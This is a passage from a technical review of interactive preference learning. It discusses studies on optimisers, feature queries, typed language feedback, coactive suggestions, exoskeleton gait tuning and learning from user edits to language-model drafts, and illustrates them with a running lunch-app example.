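None of these experiments let people explore for themselves. Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared the two approaches directly. They asked 40 novice designers, most of them master's students, to tune a virtual hand so that users could touch targets in virtual reality quickly and accurately. The virtual hand follows the real one up to a certain distance from the shoulder, then moves ahead of it so that the user can touch things beyond arm's length. The designers had four settings to adjust: that distance, how fast the hand moves ahead, and the timing and strength of a vibration that signals contact.

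Twenty of the designers led the search. They had up to 60 minutes to move sliders, try any design they liked, and run a formal test of 36 touches whenever they wanted. The other 20 tested 40 designs that a Bayesian optimiser proposed, with 36 touches each. The first ten designs were random. Everyone then selected three designs, but the optimiser-led group had to choose from those with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

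| Measure | Designer-led | Optimiser-led | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial error (overshoot past the target) | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm | Yes |
| Time to touch a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms | No |
| Time spent designing | 52 min | 78 min | Not reported |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 | Yes |
| Physical demand | 31.8 | 38.5 | No |
| Overall workload | 57.6 | 49.6 | No |
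| Room to be expressive | 44.9 | 23.0 | Yes |

The optimiser-led designs were more accurate and about as fast. People in that group reported a much weaker sense of owning the result and of agency, the feeling that they were the ones doing the designing. They were about as satisfied with and confident in their final designs as the other group.

The optimiser also covered more of the design space, which Chan and colleagues divided into 16 cells by halving the range of each setting. The optimiser's 40 designs fell into about one and a half times as many cells as the designers' own, even though the designers tried 271 designs on average. Several designers said in interviews that they had got stuck fine-tuning one idea. Some of the optimiser's coverage came from the study's setup, though, because its first ten designs were random and would be expected to land in seven or eight of the 16 cells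 on their own.

The two groups also differed in time and practice. The optimiser-led group spent 76 of its 78 minutes testing 40 designs, a number the researchers had fixed, so the extra time was mostly a result of that choice. Each person in this group made 1,440 measured touches during the tests, compared with about 450 in the designer-led group, who made further touches while trying designs informally. People who had practised more may have overshot less with any design. Chan and colleagues compared only the final results, so their comparison doesn't show what the optimiser would have achieved in 52 minutes.

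The interviews help explain the loss of agency. One participant said the trials "felt like working for the AI". People expected each proposal to improve on the last, and when the optimiser explored a new region and produced something worse, some thought it was broken and others blamed their own performance. Ten of the 20 participants wanted some kind of explanation, such as those *Comparative Explanations* (2025) attaches to pairs of options. Some also wanted to tell the optimiser which direction to try next.

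The study's most important limit is that the headset measured speed and error rather than taste. No one had to tell the optimiser what they liked, and a designer's opinion about a setting was just a guess at something the software could measure. The results are good evidence that an optimiser can help novices tune a system towards a measurable target. In preference learning, the measurements have to come from users, whose answers are less reliable than a headset's readings and whose patience can run out.

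### When the target is what people like

*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar optimiser to people's ratings of displays that show passengers what a self-driving car has detected and what it plans to do. The displays had 16 adjustable settings, and 74 participants rated the displays on trust, perceived safety, mental load and appearance, among other things. Some participants designed their own display, some saw an average of eight experts' designs, and some rated a series of designs from the optimiser, which started from either random settings or one of those designs.

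On the first day, ratings were close in all conditions, so the optimiser had no clear advantage over letting people set the display themselves. One likely reason is that it ran for only 20 rounds, while the rule of two trials plus ten per parameter would call for 162 trials for 16 settings. Over the next two days, some participants continued with the optimiser while others kept their first design, and continuing improved the ratings on every measure. Taking part may have contributed, since people might rate something more kindly while they are still adjusting it. Participants could also write comments, but the optimiser did not use them.

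### When "guided" means that the system leads

Some research uses "guided" to mean almost the opposite of explicit guidance. Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, studied tools that tell a rejected loan applicant what to change to be accepted, such as earning more each month. In their guided interface, the system led by proposing one plan at a time. The applicant rated each plan and said how achievable each change would be, and the system used the answers to choose the next plan. In their exploratory interface, users explored by viewing several plans and setting limits on any feature they could act on, but the system did not learn from their preferences.

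Twelve students used both interfaces while playing the role of invented applicants. In interviews, they tended to describe the system-led version as quicker and easier, and the user-led version as more exciting because it gave them more plans and more control. One said the user-led version allowed more detailed preferences but "took too much time and confused me". Participants valued being able to test what-if scenarios, but none of them did this much.

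Longer sessions went with higher ratings for ease of use in the system-led version (a correlation of 0.73) and lower ratings in the user-led version (−0.32). Esfahani and colleagues suggest that people saw the extra time as useful when the system was leading and as wasted when they were leading themselves. A study of 12 people is weak support for that explanation, and none of the differences in average ratings between the two interfaces was statistically significant. The paper also reports a correlation of 2.6 between session length and attractiveness, which must be an error because correlations can't exceed 1. The interviews are more useful, and suggest that people can miss having control even when they wouldn't have used it. Similarly, the designers in Chan and colleagues' study felt less ownership of designs that satisfied them just as well.

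### Exploration and the length of a user's history

Whether users welcome exploration may also depend on how much the system has already learned about their preferences. In *Exploration on Demand*, Bianchi (2025) built a film recommender that groups films by their descriptions. In its exploratory mode, about two thirds of each list comes from groups the user has rarely watched. Bianchi compared these lists with ones drawn only from familiar groups, using 300 simulated users whose histories came from real film ratings.

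| Films in the history | Exploratory list preferred, five films per list | Exploratory list preferred, ten films per list |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.3% | 37.7% |
| 50 | 72.7% | 60.8% |

Only users with the longer history liked the exploratory lists best. Bianchi's explanation is that ten films are too few to show which unfamiliar groups might appeal. Ayiku and colleagues found a similar pattern in real logs, where novelty lost its value sooner for users with short histories.

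But a language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose between Bianchi's lists. It read each user's history and picked the list it rated as more appealing, and Bianchi did not check its choices against people's. Given 50 films, the model may simply have been responding to repetition in the familiar list. The lists were also poor. At most 3% of them contained any film that the user had rated highly, compared with 65% to 80% for a standard recommender that uses similar users' ratings. The exploratory mode picked films at random within the unfamiliar groups, and the experiment did not test whether the system learned from the reactions.

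## Adding reasons to choices between alternatives

The systems in the previous section chose their own questions, but they learned only which option people preferred or how much they liked an option. Someone who has just picked a restaurant can often also say why. The system still picks the options, and the user adds a word or sentence of explicit guidance.

A choice is evidence about all the weights at once, because any of them could have produced it. A reason is mostly evidence about one. Basu and colleagues collect reasons with a feature query, which asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. They use the Bradley–Terry formula for the choice, with an added factor β₁, and a second formula for the reason:

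P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₁ × [U(A) − U(B)]))

P(names feature f) = exp(β₂ × |w_f| × gap_f) / Σ exp(β₂ × |w_i| × gap_i)

gap_f is how far apart the two options are on feature f, and the sum is over all features. β₁ sets how reliably people pick the better option, and β₂ sets how reliably they name the right feature. If β₂ is 0, people name features at random and their reasons carry no information. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of the choice times the probability of the named feature. Basu and colleagues multiply by the weight itself, but the lunch app's weights are all negative, so its formula has to use the absolute value, |w|.

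### One update with a reason

Suppose both β values are 1, and the user who picked the noodle bar now chooses between the taqueria (cheap and very hot) and the bistro (expensive and mild). The two are equally far away. The user picks the taqueria and gives price as the reason.

| What the user mainly minds | Belief before | Chance of picking the taqueria | Belief after the choice | Chance of naming price | Belief after the reason |
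|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 43% | 92% | 80% | 88% | 92% |
| Distance | 13% | 50% | 13% | 41% | 7% |
| Spiciness | 43% | 8% | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The reason adds fairly little, because the choice had already separated price from spiciness. A reason added much more after the choice between the noodle bar and the curry house, which had left those two explanations tied. Before the user has answered anything, that earlier question provides 0.28 bits of information on average as a plain comparison and 0.58 bits with a reason. By that rough measure, a reason is worth asking for if choosing and giving a reason takes less than about twice as long as choosing alone.

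Suppose the user picks the taqueria and gives spiciness as the reason. The app's beliefs become 35% price, 30% distance and 35% spiciness, which is almost an even split. The formula uses only the size of the gap between the options, and it treats the choice and the reason as separate pieces of evidence. The app therefore gives equal probability to a user who minds price but named the wrong feature and a user who hates spicy food but picked the wrong restaurant. The obvious explanation is that the user likes spicy food, but the app's three hypotheses don't include that possibility.

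Basu and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, in which a feature is a plausible reason only if it counts in favour of the chosen option. None of the three candidates would then be consistent with this answer, so the designers would at least learn that a candidate was missing.

### Teaching a car how to drive

Basu and colleagues tested feature queries on driving style. Their utility function had seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane, and each question showed two short drives in a simulator. Ten students each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature query, and the system learned one driving style from each set. The students then watched both styles in ten new traffic situations, rated each drive and chose between them. They chose the style learned with feature queries 74% of the time. They also rated it significantly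 higher for driving the way they wanted and for being a car they would like to ride in.

The reasons themselves may not account for all of this. In a pilot study, people's choices were much more reliable when a feature query came with the comparison, with an estimated β₁ of 5.65 instead of 1.6. At those values, people would pick the better of two drives half a unit apart in utility 94% of the time instead of 69%. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully, and the students said it helped them compare. But when the system was going to ask for a reason, it also picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which probably made them easier to judge.

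When simulated users named features at random as the reasons for their choices, the system still learned about as well as it did from comparisons alone. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but a real user who always cites safety and chooses by speed would mislead the system in the same direction every time.

Letting users answer "I don't know" also helped. For one simulated user, it raised the probability the system assigned to the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the system also tried to predict which questions the user would skip, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu and colleagues had expected this more accurate model of the user to improve learning, but suspect it interfered with their method for picking questions.

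### What the user leaves out

A user who explains a choice by price has also said nothing about spiciness. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat such omissions as evidence that the other features did not matter. Their system learns from choices between whole options and from choices between single features, such as whether the user prefers the colour of mushroom A or mushroom B. It minimises a weighted sum of its prediction errors on the two:

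loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole options + β × loss on single features

They found that β = 0.5 worked best. For each feature the user left out, the system also swaps the two options' values, on the assumption that the user's choice would stay the same. If the lunch user picks the noodle bar over the curry house and mentions only price, the app adds an invented comparison between a hot noodle bar and a mild curry house, and records the noodle bar as the winner. If there are six features and the user names one, a single answer can produce 31 extra comparisons.

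This works well for people who care about only one or two features. In simulation, the benefit was largest when a single feature determined the user's preferences. But people don't always list everything that matters to them. Suppose the lunch user has weights of −4 on both price and spiciness but mentions only price. They would prefer the mild curry house by 0.5 units, but the invented comparison would teach the app the opposite.

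Peng and colleagues also tested whether richer answers take more effort. They recruited 36 people online, gave them rules for scoring mushrooms, and had each person answer 30 questions of one type.

| What each group of 12 people did | Compared with choosing only |
|---|---|
| Chose a mushroom | – |
| Chose a mushroom and judged every feature | Harder, more frustrating and slower |
| Chose, judged every feature and described which ones mattered | No significant difference in difficulty, frustration or time |

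As in the simulations, the system learned best from the answers that included descriptions. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters is more natural than judging every feature. That may be true, but the people who wrote descriptions also judged every feature, so it is odd that they weren't slower too. With 12 different people in each group, chance differences between the groups could explain this. The study is better evidence that a long checklist is tiresome than that descriptions take no extra effort. The participants were also applying a rule they had been given, so they knew exactly which features mattered, whereas someone choosing lunch may not know.

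### Telling causes from coincidences

Reasons can also stop a system from learning the wrong rule from correct answers. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to handle the larger of two cubes. During training for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour, so the robot could answer every question correctly from colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours.

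The method represents each movement as a list of numbers and uses a language model to turn the user's reason, "the cube is larger", into a direction in the same space. It splits the utility of a movement into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training fits the first part to the user's choice and penalises any difference between the two movements' remainders, which should contain any effect of colour.

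In the picking task, a system trained without reasons predicted 95% of preferences correctly with the original colours and 60% after the swap. Using reasons raised these figures to 99% and 82%. Testing only with the original colours would therefore have missed most of the benefit. Simply training the system to predict the reasons as well gave only 62% after the swap, so the way it used the reasons also mattered.

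Reasons helped less when the robot learned four tasks at once. Its accuracy on picking after the swap was 77% with reasons and 71% without, and it did slightly worse on pulling with reasons. Training on more tasks had already weakened the link between colour and the right answer, since the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. The reasons came from a program and were always correct.

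The method did not need a reason for every choice. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, it still picked correctly 78% of the time after the swap.

### "Further from the stove"

Feature queries work only if the designers have listed the features and can name them in words that users understand. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) have people watch one movement instead of two and type a sentence saying how it should change, for example that the robot should move further from the stove.

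The system first has to learn what such sentences mean. Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of movements with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first. The system turns each movement into a list of numbers φ and each sentence into a list ψ of the same length. Training adjusts these lists so that ψ points in the same direction as the change from one movement to the other:

P(sentence fits the change from A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)))

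In two simulated environments, the trained system got the direction of new sentences right 83% and 85% of the time. When a user comments on a movement, the system adds ψ to φ to get an imaginary improved movement, and uses it to learn the utility function by minimising:

loss = −average of [log P(improved beats original) + log P(improved beats other changes)]

Both probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model. If the lunch user responds to a curry with "milder", the app learns from the first term that a milder curry would be better than this one. It learns from the second term that a milder curry would be better than a cheaper or a nearer one, because the user could have asked for those and didn't. Like the swaps in the mushroom study, the second term depends on the user mentioning what matters most.

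Ten people then taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each answered 20 questions by typing and 20 by comparing two movements, and half started with typing. After every five questions, they rated the best movement the robot had found so far. Measured by the area under the curve for the whole session, these ratings were significantly higher for the typed comments. In a survey about the methods, typing scored 23.9% higher on average.

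Typing was also 11.3% faster per question, although people had to write a sentence each time. Nine of the ten people found typing time-efficient, while one said the same of comparisons. However, more people found comparisons convenient (eight, versus six for typing).

Users probably save time because they watch one movement instead of two. Someone picking lunch can read two menu entries in a few seconds, so typing would probably be slower than choosing between them. The time comparison also leaves out the preparation, which took 321 recorded movements and 496 sentences for the real robot.

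### When the robot names the feature

In October 2026, Merker and colleagues tested the reverse arrangement, in which the robot names the feature whose weight is uncertain and the person then chooses with that feature in mind. The answer is therefore meant to inform a weight that was identified in advance.

The task was to carry a mug of coffee across a table while keeping it upright, low, and away from a laptop and a person. The robot had learned from ten demonstrations that neglected one of these features. Such demonstrations leave it with false beliefs, because it can't tell whether the teacher didn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

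Merker and colleagues corrected the robot's starting beliefs, or prior, by dividing the features into three groups. The robot kept what it had learned about features the demonstrations had taught well. It discarded its beliefs about the neglected feature and treated all possible weights for it as equally likely. For objects that should be irrelevant, such as an apple, it assumed a weight near zero. Active query selection then concentrated the robot's questions on the neglected feature.

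The second change was the note naming the neglected feature, which also affected how the robot interpreted the answers:

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × w_f × [φ_f(A) − φ_f(B)]))

Only the named feature f appears in this formula. If the lunch app asked a new user to focus on spiciness and the user picked the noodle bar over the curry house, the app's belief that the user mainly minds spiciness would rise from 33% to 41%. The other two explanations would each fall to 29%. Without the request, the same choice would leave price and spiciness as equally likely explanations. However, the user might ignore the request and choose by price, and the app would then wrongly infer a dislike of spicy food.

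The 12 participants did two tasks with each combination of the two changes, answering ten questions per task. In one task the robot had neglected the laptop, and in the other it had neglected the person. A simulated teacher had provided the faulty demonstrations, so everyone started from the same point. The main score was the true reward of the movements that the robot ranked highest after the ten answers.

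| Version | Consistency of the gain in reward over the plain version | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 24.7 |
| Corrected beliefs | 1.36 | 25.1 |
| Note | 1.55 | 17.6 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 |

The middle column divides the average gain by how much the gain varied between people, so it measures how consistent the gain was rather than how large. The gains from the two changes on their own did not differ significantly, and the extra gain from combining them was unlikely to be due to chance (F = 15.33, p = 0.002).

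It makes sense that the changes would reinforce each other. Corrected beliefs lead the robot to ask about the laptop, but a person without the note is still weighing four objectives at once. The note makes the person think about the laptop, but without corrected beliefs the robot may show two movements that pass it at nearly the same distance. With both changes, the person is thinking about the feature the robot is asking about.

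The note also reduced workload by about seven points, while correcting the robot's beliefs had no effect on workload. Extra information can reduce effort, as it did here by leaving people with one thing to judge instead of four. People found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, but they did not significantly prefer the versions with the note. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

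The results are among the strongest in this area, but the conditions were favourable. The note always named the right feature, whereas a robot in use would have to work out which feature its teacher had neglected, and would sometimes be wrong. All the participants followed the same four objectives, which probably helps explain the consistent gains. People with their own tastes might not agree that the laptop matters at all.

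### Whether the note helps the person or the algorithm

The October study always changed what people were told together with how the robot interpreted their answers. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), shows why this matters. In it, 12 other people taught a robot by moving its arm. Before giving three demonstrations for each task, they received no help, watched the robot's current attempt, or read a note naming the neglected feature.

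On a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible rewards, the demonstrations given after the note raised the robot's reward by 0.021. The reward fell by 0.018 with no help and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. But when the robot treated the demonstrations given after the note like any others, its reward fell by 0.017. People concentrated on the feature they had read about, but the robot benefited only when its algorithm accounted for this. When the researchers applied the same adjusted interpretation to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Some of the note's benefit in the October study may therefore have come from the algorithm as well.

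The October paper also takes its workload figures for physical demonstrations from this earlier study. Its comparison of the two teaching methods is therefore rather loose, because one group moved a real arm three times per task, while the other watched simulated movements on a screen and answered ten questions per task. Merker and colleagues also compared only the versions with a note. Questions without a note scored 24.7 for workload, about the same as the 24.2 for demonstrations with a note. Answering questions may therefore be less work than giving demonstrations only when people know what to look for.

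### Richer feedback does not always win

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. It tested them in ten simulated tasks, most of which involved controlling a moving body or a car in traffic. For each type, a program generated 10,000 pieces of feedback, at first without errors. The researchers trained a reward function on them, and then trained an agent to maximise it.

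The two descriptive types of feedback generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. In some tasks, no type produced an agent that performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Combining all six types did not reliably help. The combination matched the best single type in one running task, but did no better than the average type in a walking task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, performance fell less with descriptions than with ratings and comparisons.

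The descriptions in this study, though, were average true rewards that the program assigned to groups of similar moments, not sentences. This is like telling the lunch app the exact utility of 10,000 kinds of lunch. No real user could do that. Even at five seconds each, 10,000 answers would take 14 hours. The study is good evidence that the best type of feedback depends on the task, but weak evidence that people should describe what they want.

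### Equal questions or equal time

All the experiments above held the number of questions or pieces of feedback constant with and without the extra guidance, rather than the amount of time people had.

| Study | What was equal | What happened to time |
|---|---|---|
| Driving styles (Basu and colleagues) | 20 questions of each type | Not equalised |
| Mushrooms (Peng and colleagues) | 30 questions per person | Recorded, not equalised |
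| Typed comments (Yang and colleagues) | 20 questions of each type | 11.3% less per question with typing |
| Cubes (Hwang and colleagues) | Number of comparisons | Simulated users only |
| Notes about features (Merker and colleagues) | 10 questions per task | Not equalised |
| Six feedback types (Metz and colleagues) | 10,000 pieces of feedback | Simulated users only |

The robot with typed comments would probably keep its advantage given equal time, since its questions took less time and were more informative. The notes in the October study probably would too, because people only had to read one sentence before each set of ten questions. The result for the driving study is harder to predict, since each of its richer questions required a second answer.

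*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment that fixed the time users spent but did not involve reasons. Ten experienced users spent seven rounds of three minutes with each of two interfaces. They expressed 86.7% more preferences with the interface for comparing groups of behaviours than with the one for comparing two at a time. Comparisons without reasons can therefore become much faster too, so a method that asks for reasons should have to outperform a fast comparison interface.

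Asking for reasons less often would also save the user time. If an explained answer takes 3.4 times as long as a plain one, as in the ProCompNav study, explaining one choice in four takes only 1.6 times as long as explaining none. In the cube-picking task, explaining one choice in four kept most of the benefit.

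## Suggesting a better alternative

When a user gives a reason, the system learns what was wrong with its options but still has to find a better one. Often the user already has one in mind. If the lunch app proposes the curry house, the user can answer "I'd rather go to the noodle bar", and the app learns of a specific place the user prefers. This is coactive feedback, in which the user answers a proposal with an alternative that is somewhat better but not necessarily the best.

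Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) set out the theory in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* and observed that people already treat software this way. For example, a film service recommends one film, and the customer browses and rents another. Someone translates a web page with a program and then fixes a few sentences.

### Moving the weights towards the answer

The system scores every option with its current weights and shows the one with the highest score. If φ(shown) and φ(better) are the feature values of the option shown and of the user's alternative, the update is:

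new w = old w + φ(better) − φ(shown)

A feature's weight rises if the alternative has more of that feature and falls if it has less. Suppose the lunch user cares mainly about price, with true weights of −4, −1 and −1, and the app starts with every weight at zero. All the restaurants tie, so the app proposes the curry house arbitrarily.

| App proposes | User answers | Change in weights (price, distance, spiciness) | Weights afterwards |
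|---|---|---|---|
| Curry house | Noodle bar | −0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 |
| Noodle bar | Taqueria | −0.1, −0.4, +0.7 | −0.6, 0.1, 0.2 |

After two answers, the app ranks the taqueria first, then the noodle bar, the curry house and the bistro, which is the user's true order. Its weights are still wrong, because they imply that the user slightly enjoys walking and hot food. The error doesn't affect the ranking of these four places, but given two equally cheap restaurants, the app would pick the one that is farther away and serves hotter food. The user's alternative differs from the proposal in several features at once, so it has the same ambiguity as a comparison.

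### How much better the alternative has to be

Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of an answer by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves. Feedback is α-informative if:

U(better) − U(shown) ≥ α × [U(best) − U(shown)] − ξ

Here α is between 0 and 1, and ξ is an allowance for answers that fall short. Suppose the app proposes the bistro, which scores −4.0 for this user. The best place, the taqueria, scores −1.6, so the largest possible gain is 2.4. Answering with the noodle bar gains 2.3, which is 0.96 of the maximum. Answering with the curry house gains only 0.3, about 0.13 of the maximum, but it is still a valid answer.

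The theory then limits the average regret over T rounds:

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (average ξ) / α

R is the greatest length that a list of feature values can have, and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's true weights. The proof takes three steps:

1. The option shown always has the highest score under the current weights, so the user's answer never pushes the weights further in the direction they already point. That keeps them from growing quickly, and after T rounds their length is at most 2R√T.
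2. Each answer increases the overlap between the learned and true weights, w·w*, by exactly the utility that the answer gained.
3. The overlap can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the gains add up to at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Each gain is at least α times that round's regret, apart from the allowance ξ, and dividing by α and T gives the bound.

Halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many rounds, and no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. The number of rounds needed for the same bound also scales with 1/α², so lowering α from 0.5 to 0.2 multiplies it by 6.25.

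The second term doesn't shrink with time. If answers fall short by 0.1 units on average, the guarantee never gets below 0.2 units when α is 0.5, or below 0.5 units when α is 0.2. Mistakes therefore matter more when the user's improvements are small.

The bound is far too pessimistic as a forecast. Guaranteeing the lunch user an average regret of half a unit would take 3,456 lunches at α = 0.5 and 21,600 at α = 0.2, or about 14 and 86 years of working days. In a simulation with film ratings, Shivaswamy and Joachims found that regret fell substantially within tens of recommendations, even with moderate α. In a web search simulation, lowering α from 1.0 to 0.1 raised regret by much less than the factor of ten that the bound allows. The simulated user only had to meet the minimum standard and often did much better.

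### Why the system doesn't need to explore

The lunch app in the first section might have had to send its user to a worse restaurant to find out whether they minded price or spiciness. A coactive version always proposes its current best guess, and the first step of the proof depends on this. If the guess is poor, the user answers with something better and the app learns from the difference. Under strict α-informative feedback, a user who has nothing better to suggest has already been given the best option, so there is no regret.

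Suggesting a better alternative still requires exploration, but the user does it. When a system learns from comparisons, it usually chooses both options. Here, the user finds the second option by browsing menus or remembering last month's lunches, and doesn't have to eat a bad lunch to do so. This works less well for tastes the user has never discovered.

Sometimes the system can infer the better alternative without asking for it. Shivaswamy and Joachims reanalysed a study in which 16 students used Google to answer ten questions each. For each search, they moved the results the student had clicked to the top of the list. According to relevance rankings from five assessors, the new list was better for about 60% of searches and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the list hadn't changed because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The clicks remained reliable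 even when the researchers had secretly reversed Google's top ten. The students were only trying to find answers, not explicitly guiding the system, but their clicks met the theory's main requirement that the alternative usually be an improvement.

### Suggestions for a walking robot

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, combined user suggestions with system exploration. They wanted to find the most comfortable gait, or way of walking, for each wearer of Atalante, a motorised exoskeleton that moves the legs. Their algorithm, CoSpar, keeps a Gaussian process model of the wearer's utility. For each trial, it draws one plausible utility function from the model and tries the gait with the highest utility under that function. The wearer compares recent gaits and can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. CoSpar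 turns the suggestion into a specific gait and records that the wearer prefers it to the one just tried.

The researchers first tested CoSpar on 100 random utility functions with two adjustable settings, allowing 150 trials for each. They tried three ways of collecting comparisons, and adding suggestions improved learning in all of them.

| How the simulated wearer compared gaits | Comparisons in 150 trials | Extra preferences from suggestions |
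|---|---|---|
| Two new gaits per round | 75 | Up to 150 |
| Three new gaits per round | 150 | Up to 150 |
| Each gait with the one before | 149 | Up to 150 |

Suggestions could therefore double or triple the number of preferences, so the extra data alone would probably account for some of the gain. Counting trials is reasonable for an exoskeleton, because walking takes much more time than saying "longer". But the experiment doesn't show that a suggestion teaches the system more than another comparison would.

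The suggestions were also unrealistically good. The program calculated the slope of the true utility function at each gait and suggested a change of 5% or 10% in the steeper direction, or made no suggestion where the function was nearly flat. A real wearer can judge only by discomfort, and may blame the length of the step when the problem is its speed.

Three able-bodied people then tried 20 gaits each, with step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial they compared the gait with the previous one and could suggest a longer or shorter step. At the end, each person walked with the gaits that CoSpar rated highest, average and lowest, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the same order as CoSpar. The result is encouraging, although these gaits should have been easy to tell apart. It doesn't show whether the suggestions helped, because no one used a version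 without them.

A follow-up, *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), extended the method to six settings, including step width and pelvis tilt, but left the same gap. Suggestions again sped up learning in simulation, but the program discarded any that didn't truly improve the gait. The paper's formula for its test functions is also linear, so a change that helps one gait helps every gait, which is about the easiest case for a suggestion.

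Six people then completed 30 trials each and compared the predicted best gait with four random ones. Four of them preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. Everyone could make suggestions throughout, so the human trials support the system as a whole but don't isolate the effect of the suggestions.

### Editing a draft

People who use a language model to write an email often correct the draft before sending it. The corrected version is coactive feedback, since it is presumably better than the draft but may not be the best email the person could have written. Providing this feedback takes no extra effort, because the user needed a usable email anyway.

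Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test called PRELUDE in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. In each round the system writes a text, the user edits it, and the test counts the tokens the user inserted, deleted or replaced. The aim is to keep the total low over 200 rounds, so early mistakes count, as they do with regret.

Their own method, CIPHER, learns from edits without changing the language model's weights. After a substantial edit, it prompts the model to describe the preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points", and stores the description with the source text. For a new text, it looks up the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. Users could in principle read and correct these descriptions.

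GPT-4 simulated a user with a different preference for each kind of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The system wasn't told which kind of document it had. For methods with several variants, the table shows the best variant for each task.

| What the system used | Tokens edited, summaries | Tokens edited, emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
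| Similar past drafts and their edits | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| One general description of all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Descriptions from similar texts (CIPHER) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut editing by just under a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. These were 37% and 78% of the reductions possible if the system had known the user's true preferences. Showing the model past edits without explaining them hardly helped with emails, which suggests that working out the reasons for the edits was worthwhile. Using a single description of the user's preferences for every kind of text made summaries worse than no learning, because the system in effect learned that the user wants bullet points and then used them in a children's story.

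Gao and colleagues also asked three people to edit some of the summaries, but told them which preference to follow. The editors made about twice as many changes to CIPHER's summaries as to those written with the true preference. Because they weren't editing to their own taste, this check doesn't show how well CIPHER would learn a real person's preferences.

### Strong and weak editors

With enough edits, developers can also retrain the model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that developers can treat an edit as an example to imitate, as a preference for the edited text over the draft, or as a score for how bad the draft was. Their experiments tested the first two, separately and together.

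Which works better depends on how thoroughly people edit. Misra and colleagues simulated a strong user, who fixes everything that conflicts with their preferences, and a weak user, who fixes only a random selection each time. If both want a short, emotional summary addressed to "you", the weak user may shorten the draft and leave the rest. The weak user's edits therefore achieve less of the possible improvement.

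The researchers trained a small model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails and tested it on 200 new texts. The strong user did the editing in every test. The scores are word changes per word of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
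| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Imitating a weak user's summaries was almost useless. A model that copies half-corrected text learns to write it, and Misra and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind may not remove this error. Learning from the preference avoids the problem because it uses the direction of the change and doesn't treat the edited text as the goal. The coactive update works with small improvements for much the same reason. However, the models trained on preferences tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers trimmed the repetitions before scoring, but on the strong user's summaries this method still did worse than no training.

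Training on both signals gave by far the best summaries but failed on emails from the weak user. Misra and colleagues therefore also tried switching between the trained models during use, based on how much editing each model's drafts had needed so far. Switching had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method. It also reintroduces exploration, because the system has to give the user some drafts from worse models to find out which model is best.

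Language models made all the edits. At a minute each, 20,000 edits would take one person 333 hours, so this kind of training is more realistic for a company that pools edits from many users than for a system that learns one person's style. Pooling works only to the extent that those users want the same thing.

### Small changes that stop too soon

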